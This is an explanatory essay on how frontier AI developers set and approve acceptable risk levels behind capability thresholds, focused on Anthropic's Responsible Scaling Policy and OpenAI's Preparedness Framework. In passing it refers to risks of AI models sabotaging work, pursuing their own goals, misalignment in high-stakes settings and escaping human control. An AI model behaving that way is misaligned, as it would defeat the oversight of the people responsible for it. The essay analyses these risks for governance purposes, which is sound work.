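# Who Approves the Acceptable Risk Levels Behind Frontier AI Capability Thresholds

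## How a capability threshold contains a decision about acceptable risk

A capability threshold describes an ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt once an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches it. A typical one is "Can help a novice make a known biological weapon". Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, publish such thresholds in safety frameworks, which are their policies for keeping severe risks from those models at a level the developer accepts. Anthropic and OpenAI published early frameworks in late 2023, and thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

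The frameworks cover much the same dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and advanced autonomous behaviour by models. It also finds that developers differ in how they define their thresholds, how often they test, and what they promise to do when a model crosses a threshold.

A capability threshold works as an if-then rule. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two steps. The developer first tests whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether they make the model safe enough to release or train further.

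The threshold "can help a novice make a known biological weapon" does not mention a probability, but someone chose that ability as the trigger rather than a weaker one, and someone will decide what "safe enough" means once a model reaches it. Both choices determine the risk to other people, most of whom have no connection with the company.

### Estimating a risk and accepting one

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Risk assessment means estimating both, and risk management means deciding what to do given the estimate, including how much risk to accept. (Some standards use "risk management" for the whole process.) Expertise helps with the estimate in a way that it does not help with the decision. A virologist may know better than anyone how often a novice would fail to grow a virus, and still have no special standing to decide how much risk the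 neighbours should bear.

Established practice separates the decision about acceptable risk from the estimate of risk by making the decision first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, then analyses the risk and compares the estimate with those criteria. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds protections and assesses again. Inherent risk is the risk before those protections, and residual risk is the risk that remains after them. The acceptable risk level is the amount of residual risk a decision-maker allows, whether stated as a number or implied by a rule.

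A risk threshold is an acceptable level of risk stated explicitly, as a likelihood and a severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

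AI developers rarely publish thresholds stated as levels of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that developers use capabilities instead because they are easier to measure than risks and indicate danger better than the other simple measure, the amount of computing power used in training. But a capability is only a proxy for risk. How much harm follows from it depends on who tries to misuse the model, what defences they meet, and how the developer releases it.

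### The case for stating the risk first

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to what people care about, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to rely on risk thresholds. It therefore proposes that a company first define risk thresholds, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when it makes decisions about a model. The paper adds that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and that these thresholds should arguably play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates improve.

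The estimates have improved somewhat since, though not enough to change the advice. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to translate companies' capability thresholds into expected harm, which they calculate for each route of attack as

attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

For cyberattacks, they were able to build a model. They based it on an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage globally each year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and chose the remaining parameters themselves for illustration. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical limit. That is a good reason to use capability thresholds as the working tool. But it does not excuse a company from the first step of the proposal, because a company that skips it still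 accepts some level of risk without writing it down.

### An example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is an invention. Suppose that two groups a year attempt an attack with a particular biological agent, and that society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that an attack succeeds. With two attempts, each may succeed with probability at most

0.0001 ÷ 2 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000. (Strictly, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − p)², but at this size that is as good as 2p.) If society accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance instead, the limit for each attempt rises tenfold, to 0.0005.

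A laboratory cannot directly measure a probability as low as 0.00005, because showing with 95 percent confidence that novices succeed less often than that would require about 60,000 of them to try and all of them to fail. So a developer tests something easier, such as whether novices can write a workable protocol with the model's help, and asks experts to estimate the chance of completing the remaining steps. Suppose the experts think that 1 in 1,000 attackers with a workable protocol would carry it through to an attack, and that attackers without one always fail. The accepted risk then determines the test's pass mark. At most 5 percent of novices may produce a workable protocol with the model's help under the 1 in 10,000 standard, compared with 50 percent under the 1 in 1,000 standard.

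A test result of 20 percent means a yearly risk of 2 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. The model fails the 1 in 10,000 standard by a factor of four but passes the 1 in 1,000 standard by a factor of 2.5. Both verdicts rest on the same evidence, so no further experiment on the model could settle which is right.

If the company publishes only the 50 percent pass mark, outsiders cannot tell how much risk it accepted. It may have accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. Or it may have accepted 1 in 10,000 and believed that only 1 in 10,000 attackers with a protocol would succeed, which gives the same pass mark. Readers could distinguish a generous tolerance from an optimistic estimate only if the company also published its accepted level of risk.

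### Choices of value inside a threshold

The accepted probability is the most visible judgment in the example, but several others come before it or sit beside it.

Someone has to decide which harms a framework covers. Frameworks concentrate on sudden, large-scale harm, and only a minority address unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability tests are poorly suited to assessing risks to fundamental rights, because a model's performance may not reveal them. A framework can therefore omit a harm because it is hard to test for, even if no one has argued that the harm is tolerable.

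A threshold also depends on a severity floor, the size a harm must reach before the threshold applies. With a floor of 1,000 deaths, for example, the policy would not cover an attack that kills 900. These floors vary considerably. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tested only attack scenarios aimed at 100 casualties or more. Recent state laws in California and New York use death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic's 2023 framework used thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) finds no rigorous justification for Anthropic's figures and observes that a company could argue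 for a higher floor to place its own system in a lower risk class. She calls this a question of "authority and power in defining the value of human life", which seems right.

Even calculating expected harm involves a judgment about severity. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 100 chance of 10 deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Many people would accept the second risk but refuse the first, because a society can recover from some losses more easily than others.

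A safety margin is the gap a developer leaves between the result that triggers action and the result it believes to be dangerous. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, users may improve the model after release, and safeguards may be weaker than they looked. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the margin should cover all of these. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out the margin. In the invented example, a twofold margin would lower the pass mark from 5 to 2.5 percent. How wide to make the margin depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a harmless one, which developers cannot determine by measurement.

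The burden of proof may matter more than any of the numbers. Gupta and colleagues count a model's help to would-be attackers as material only when it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. This is ordinary good practice in science, but as a rule for release it would treat a model as safe until a study proved otherwise, so a small or noisy study would favour release. Kasirzadeh suggests considering the precautionary principle for the higher safety levels, under which those who want to go ahead must show that the action is not harmful. Developers sometimes lean towards precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

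Finally, setting a threshold involves deciding whether benefits can offset risk. A model that helps with vaccine design may also help with weapons, and a developer that refuses every such model gives up the vaccines too. Weighing the two is reasonable in principle, but the developer earns money from the benefits, while the risk falls largely on people who may never use the product. Ziosi and colleagues also note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is deep or harms are hard to quantify. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, writes that determining acceptable trade-offs "requires inclusive public discourse, diverse stakeholder input, and appropriate governance structures".

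### The baseline that moves

The choice of baseline causes the most trouble in practice. Developers increasingly measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline, instead of total risk. This is reasonable because a model that repeats dangerous instructions already found in a library book adds little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise holds that a model anyone can download adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided the increase is measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks kills far more people than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

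It is difficult to decide what a model's risk should be compared with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a world without language models, largely from historical frequencies, and then estimates how much risk the models add. Other assessors compare a new model with the developer's previous one or with a competitor's. Williams and colleagues found that six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated in their frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards once a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

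Limiting the increase in risk from each model does not limit the total increase, as a second hypothetical example shows. Suppose the limit of 0.00005 per attempt now applies to the increase a model causes, and three companies release models in turn, each adding 0.00004. If each company compares its model with the best one already available, all three models pass. But compared with a world without AI, the total increase after the third release is 0.00012, more than twice the limit.

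Chen and Alaga (2025) describe this pattern in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and find that developers do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as a baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk.

Companies that keep a competitor clause have a serious argument for it, since one firm's expensive safeguards may do little to protect the world when a rival already offers the same dangerous capability without them. Williams and colleagues reply that this argument holds only under conditions that often aren't met. Attackers would have to know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Harms such as bad health advice grow with the number of users,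 whatever rivals do. And if one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the total risk. A company would also need to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work, but developers struggle to establish either even for their own models.

Freezing the baseline, for example at the technology available in 2023, avoids the upward drift. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could handicap a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that it does not account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI. Both objections have force when a company acts alone, but much less against a common limit that binds all developers, which no single company can impose.

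The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a current example of comparison with a rival model. Before releasing Beam, its developer tested whether it helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, another developer's model, did. Nine of the ten participants with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledges the small sample and an outlier. The result is mildly reassuring, and the developer used it as only one of several inputs. But a trial with ten people per group can reveal only a large effect, and the two groups could have scored about the same even if both models had helped a great deal.

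### Who decides, and five questions to ask

Four different acts can stand behind an acceptable risk level, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Approval is a company's own sign-off. However careful and well documented, it binds only the company and does not show that anyone else has consented. External review is an examination of the developer's risk assessment by an outside party, which may or may not have power over the decision. A reviewer can confirm that the 20 percent in the invented example is sound without having any say in whether the pass mark should be 5 or 50. Legal authorisation means that the law permits the activity, either through a licence or because no rule forbids it. A statute may require a company to write and follow a safety framework but still let the company choose the level of risk.

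An acceptable risk level is ratified when a body with recognised authority over the people exposed adopts the level itself. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Public bodies have adopted bad levels, so ratification does not make a level correct, but it does mean that someone answerable to the people at risk has taken responsibility for it. In AI, risk tolerances are often left up to the companies, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

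We can tell which of these acts has taken place by asking five questions, which apply equally well to medicines, climate targets and AI models.

- **Who proposed the level?** The proposer usually frames the options, even where somebody else makes the choice.
- **Who adopted it?** This may be a chief executive, a regulator, a legislature or a meeting of governments.
- **By what authority?** A company's authority comes from control of its own product. A regulator's comes from a statute, and so at one remove from voters.
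- **Who had a hearing?** Consultation with experts on the estimate is different from consultation with exposed people on what they will accept.
- **Who can revise it?** A limit means less if the party it restrains can loosen it when it begins to bind.

Developers can revise their frameworks quickly. Williams and colleagues report that in February 2025 Google DeepMind's framework gained a sentence making the company's adoption of its protocols potentially dependent on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company had removed the sentence by the end of September.

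## Anthropic: a risk and benefit decision made by the company

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The first version promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's models at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, no longer includes that promise. Anthropic instead publishes its own assessment of the risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

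### The promise of 2023 and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's original promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If the safeguards were inadequate, work on the model had to stop until they were sufficient. Anthropic expressed the acceptable level through AI Safety Levels, each listing the controls a model needed once it reached a given capability.

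The early revisions kept this promise but eased the rules around it. In October 2024, version 2.0 lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three to six months. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin, because Anthropic thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish the margin. Version 2.2 no longer required the third safety level to stop sophisticated insiders, a change made in the same month that Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. Each change has a sensible explanation, but Anthropic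 itself decided whether that explanation was good enough to relax a rule meant to restrain it.

By early 2026, Anthropic's threshold for models that could automate AI research had become hard to apply. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole structure.

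### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four capability thresholds. For each one, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, more demanding recommendations for all frontier developers. Under these recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic aims to promote the recommendations, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

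Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while others continue without any, the least careful companies determine the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Pausing could therefore keep a company's own risk low but leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

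This is a serious argument, and a promise that a company would abandon under pressure is worth little. But Anthropic partly shapes its competitors' behaviour, which the argument takes as given. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways in which the company may speed up its rivals. They can train their models on Claude's outputs, infer from Anthropic's models how to improve their own, and attract investment because Anthropic has shown that the business works. A pause by a leading developer might therefore slow the others somewhat. Anthropic replies that it isn't obvious whether faster progress raises or lowers the overall risk, since it could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. That may be right, but the same uncertainty makes it harder to know that pausing alone would do harm.

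Some commitments to delay remain in an appendix. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

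Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. In that case, Anthropic promises only to strongly consider a pause.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the aim as letting safety measures keep up with development. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a setback that no rule requires. However, none of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks,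 and Anthropic can end the delay itself.

### Who approves a Risk Report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Version 3.4 sets out the steps:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts for comments too.
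3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They also make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any development or deployment plans that follow from it.
4. These two send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the Board.

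The Board and the Trust thus normally learn of a decision that the executives have already made. They must approve the report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, as when Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high but argues that its own models add relatively little. It makes sense to send the hardest decisions to more people, but this safeguard depends on Anthropic's own finding that the absolute risk is high. If Anthropic rates that risk low, the two executives can approve the report on their own.

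Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The Trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who analyses AI companies' safety documents, examined Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

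The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board must approve them. The Board must consult the Trust but does not need its consent. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. No outside body has to agree to the changes, and there is no public comment period. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

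### External review and the arrangement with METR

Anthropic must arrange an external review, public or private, whenever the Trust requests one. Otherwise, review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report and, unless the review is private, publish their opinion of its reasoning and redactions. They receive the report within a week of when the Board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, so the executives will usually have decided before the review is finished. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews earlier in future, but it does not offer reviewers a veto.

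Anthropic has also sought reviews voluntarily, mostly from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In its February risk report, the company rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. In May, more than two months after the report came out, METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

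The terms of review have since changed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't block publication. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors.

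How much this helps the public depends on what the evaluators may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. This is clearly better than a review the company could suppress, though readers must take much of the reasoning on trust.

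The most consequential disagreement was over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have brought before. In August, it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

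Anthropic had revised this threshold on 8 July, a week before the date to which the report applied. The revision made clear that AI progress must actually speed up, so AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes would not meet the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define. On 10 November, in an amendment to its share-offering filing, the company declared the threshold met after all, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner found no separate announcement on the policy page. The declaration counts against any suspicion that Anthropic would keep redefining the threshold to avoid reaching it. However, it is unclear whether the declaration makes an external review compulsory. Unless the Trust requests one, a review is required only when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold,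 and Anthropic does not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has done so.

### One threshold, before and after May 2026

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons contains many decisions about acceptable risk in a few lines of text. Anthropic rewrote it in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern".

| Choice | Wording in February 2026 | Wording since May 2026 |
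|---|---|---|
| How much the model helps | It significantly helps | It substitutes for scarce human expertise, from design through to deployment |
| Who receives the help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of top programmes |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
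| What the team could do otherwise | Not stated | What it could do with, for example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Two of these changes make the threshold easier to reach. The minimum severity is now harm on the scale of the pandemic, rather than far beyond it. Anthropic has also suggested a fixed baseline, which would not drift upward.

The change in the first row has the opposite effect. Suppose that a model cuts a weapons team's work from five years to one, but the team still needs a leading specialist for a single step. That is significant help in the ordinary sense, but the model may not meet the new threshold, which requires that the team be able to do without a specialist whom only a few hundred people in the world could replace. Neither wording addresses how likely it is that such a team exists, or how likely an attack may become before Anthropic has to act.

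According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged in its August report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, but found that they do not meet the revised threshold. The models might have met the February wording on the degree of help alone, but we can't be sure they would have, because that wording also required a worse weapon. Anthropic disclosed the change in a section of its August *Risk Report* (2026), so readers can see that the threshold changed, though they had no part in deciding whether it should.

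Anthropic would not stop work even if a model crossed the threshold. It plans to extend its existing safeguards to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should show that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal the model. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

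### How Anthropic argues that the benefits justify the risk

The February Risk Report, the first under version 3, shows how the company gets from test results to a decision about novel weapons. On questions about engineering harmless biological agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60, against 0.14 for people with PhDs. In another trial, PhD-level experts tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their attempts contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had treated an average of 1.8 or more as enough to rule out the danger. Specialists who questioned the model over two days found it useful for speeding up research but not consistently capable of original ideas.

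Anthropic concluded that the model could not give substantial help with novel weapons, and rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". It also admitted that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of help would matter most, so it is hard to say what level of risk a figure such as 1.8 critical failures represents.

Anthropic then made a value judgment. Its strongest filters against weapons research did not cover all the uses that this threat might involve, and it argued that extending them to every such use could seriously hold back beneficial work in the life sciences. It was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would "pass a cost-benefit test from a societal point of view". Anthropic may well be right that broader filters would slow medical research, but by leaving the filters as they were, it provisionally decided on the public's behalf how much pandemic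 risk the public should accept in exchange for faster progress in biology.

Of the other three risks in the report, Anthropic rated automated research as very low, and sabotage by AI models and known chemical and biological weapons as very low "but not negligible." It then listed the good it can do as a leading AI company, including discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofits, safety techniques that other developers have adopted, and advice to policymakers that carries more weight because Anthropic builds AI models itself. Its two-sentence determination was that risks were low, with a caveat about accelerating other developers, and that continued development passed a societal cost-benefit test because it kept the company in a position to do these things.

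Anthropic does not attach a probability to "low" in this argument, estimate the size of the benefits, or compare its plans with an alternative such as releasing the same models more slowly. These omissions matter little if the risks really are low, because almost any benefit would then be enough. But Anthropic expects the discussion of benefits to become more important if risks rise, and the method looks weak for that case. The main benefit Anthropic counts is its own place at the frontier, which is also the source of its income. It adds that there are limits to what it would accept to keep that place, but it does not identify any in the report.

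### The case against letting the company judge

Critics object first to the conflict of interest. The executives who decide whether a risk is worth taking run a company whose value depends on that decision. Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, a public statement drew attention to the company's risk-taking, and more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed it, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Center for AI Safety publishes that newsletter and led the statement, so the newsletter is not a neutral source, but the conflict of interest is clear without it.

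A second objection is that developers can change their thresholds too easily. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading developer would change the threshold or find a way round it. He accepts that rules must sometimes loosen, because otherwise nobody would write strict ones. But he thinks a company should need a much better reason to loosen them than it now does, especially when a decision is pending, and should sometimes honour a threshold it now considers mistaken. He considers the new scenario in the revised weapons threshold reasonable as the main one, but worries about ignoring all others.

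I find this objection stronger than the first, because it would apply even to a company with no shareholders.

Committing to a threshold in advance is useful because a company may see the decision differently once a model is ready and a release date is near. The commitment loses much of this value if the company can rewrite the threshold at that point.

The defence rests on what Anthropic has disclosed and done. The policy obliges it to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. Mowshowitz himself was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports, but changed his mind because they contain alarming information that the company did not have to reveal. He also thinks that Anthropic's decisions about which models to release seem to have been good so far. Some of its public goals have also been demanding. For example, it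 set itself the target of finding weaknesses in its own weapons filters at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own judgement, it met this target in October, almost three months early.

Even a candid and careful company may lack the standing to decide what risk other people should bear, and Anthropic comes close to conceding this. In version 3.4, it says that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. Those third parties would decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. Anthropic suggests that, until then, independent auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes. METR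 already does some of this review, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether Anthropic's argument is good enough.

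## OpenAI: the first model to reach a Critical threshold

Anthropic issued five versions of its own policy in 2026, but OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, when it released Astra that September. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, the framework's highest level. OpenAI had described well in advance which abilities would make a model Critical, but it only worked out which safeguards would make such a model safe enough in the weeks before the release.

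### What the framework tracks

OpenAI (2023) introduced the first version of its Preparedness Framework as a "living document". It had "low" and "medium" levels as well as higher ones, and OpenAI judged its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the safeguarded model. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), drops the lower levels and the retest, which OpenAI now considers flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two versions by ailabwatch, agrees that the old approach to misuse was "deeply confused". But the retest gave a result on the same scale as the original test, while the second version relies on a judgment about whether the safeguards do enough.

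The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- It is plausible, so that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- It is measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
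- It is severe by the definition above.
- It is net new, meaning that people could not bring about the same outcome with the tools of, for example, 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable, so a danger can leave the list of tracked risks without anyone having judged it tolerable. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a lesser category, for further research, partly because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. It also stopped tracking persuasion, which it thought did not fit the criteria. Three tracked areas remain, each with two thresholds.

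| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
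| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches a Critical threshold, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. At all three Critical thresholds, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An appendix gives examples of what might meet the High standard, but the framework has none for Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold.

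### An acceptable level without a number

To go ahead, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This phrase sets the acceptable risk level for the whole framework, but OpenAI does not attach a probability to it. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and set a threshold for how well it must work. They might count how often testers defeat a model's refusals, or time how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered weakness. The framework gives examples of such measures but no thresholds for them.

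OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written to comply with Californian and European law and refers more directly to acceptable risk. It covers harms above 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a far lower minimum than the one OpenAI chose for itself in its other framework. It describes estimates of severity and probability, "appropriate safety margins", and a written justification for accepting the remaining risk. But it also does not state what level of risk is acceptable. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk", wording that the other framework also uses.

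### Who accepts the residual risk

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. Under the framework, any further demands it makes should be as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible. OpenAI's leadership then considers the group's advice and makes the final decision (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

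"Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and appoints the advisory group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership may act without the group's advice, so the group cannot delay a decision by withholding it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand information. The board can reverse a decision where necessary, but leadership does not need its consent beforehand.

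The advisory group also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. The group may ask outside experts to comment on the evidence. People exposed to the risk have no part in setting the acceptable level. The framework does at least state openly that accepting residual risk is a decision, and it specifies which office makes it.

### When a competitor releases a riskier model

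OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

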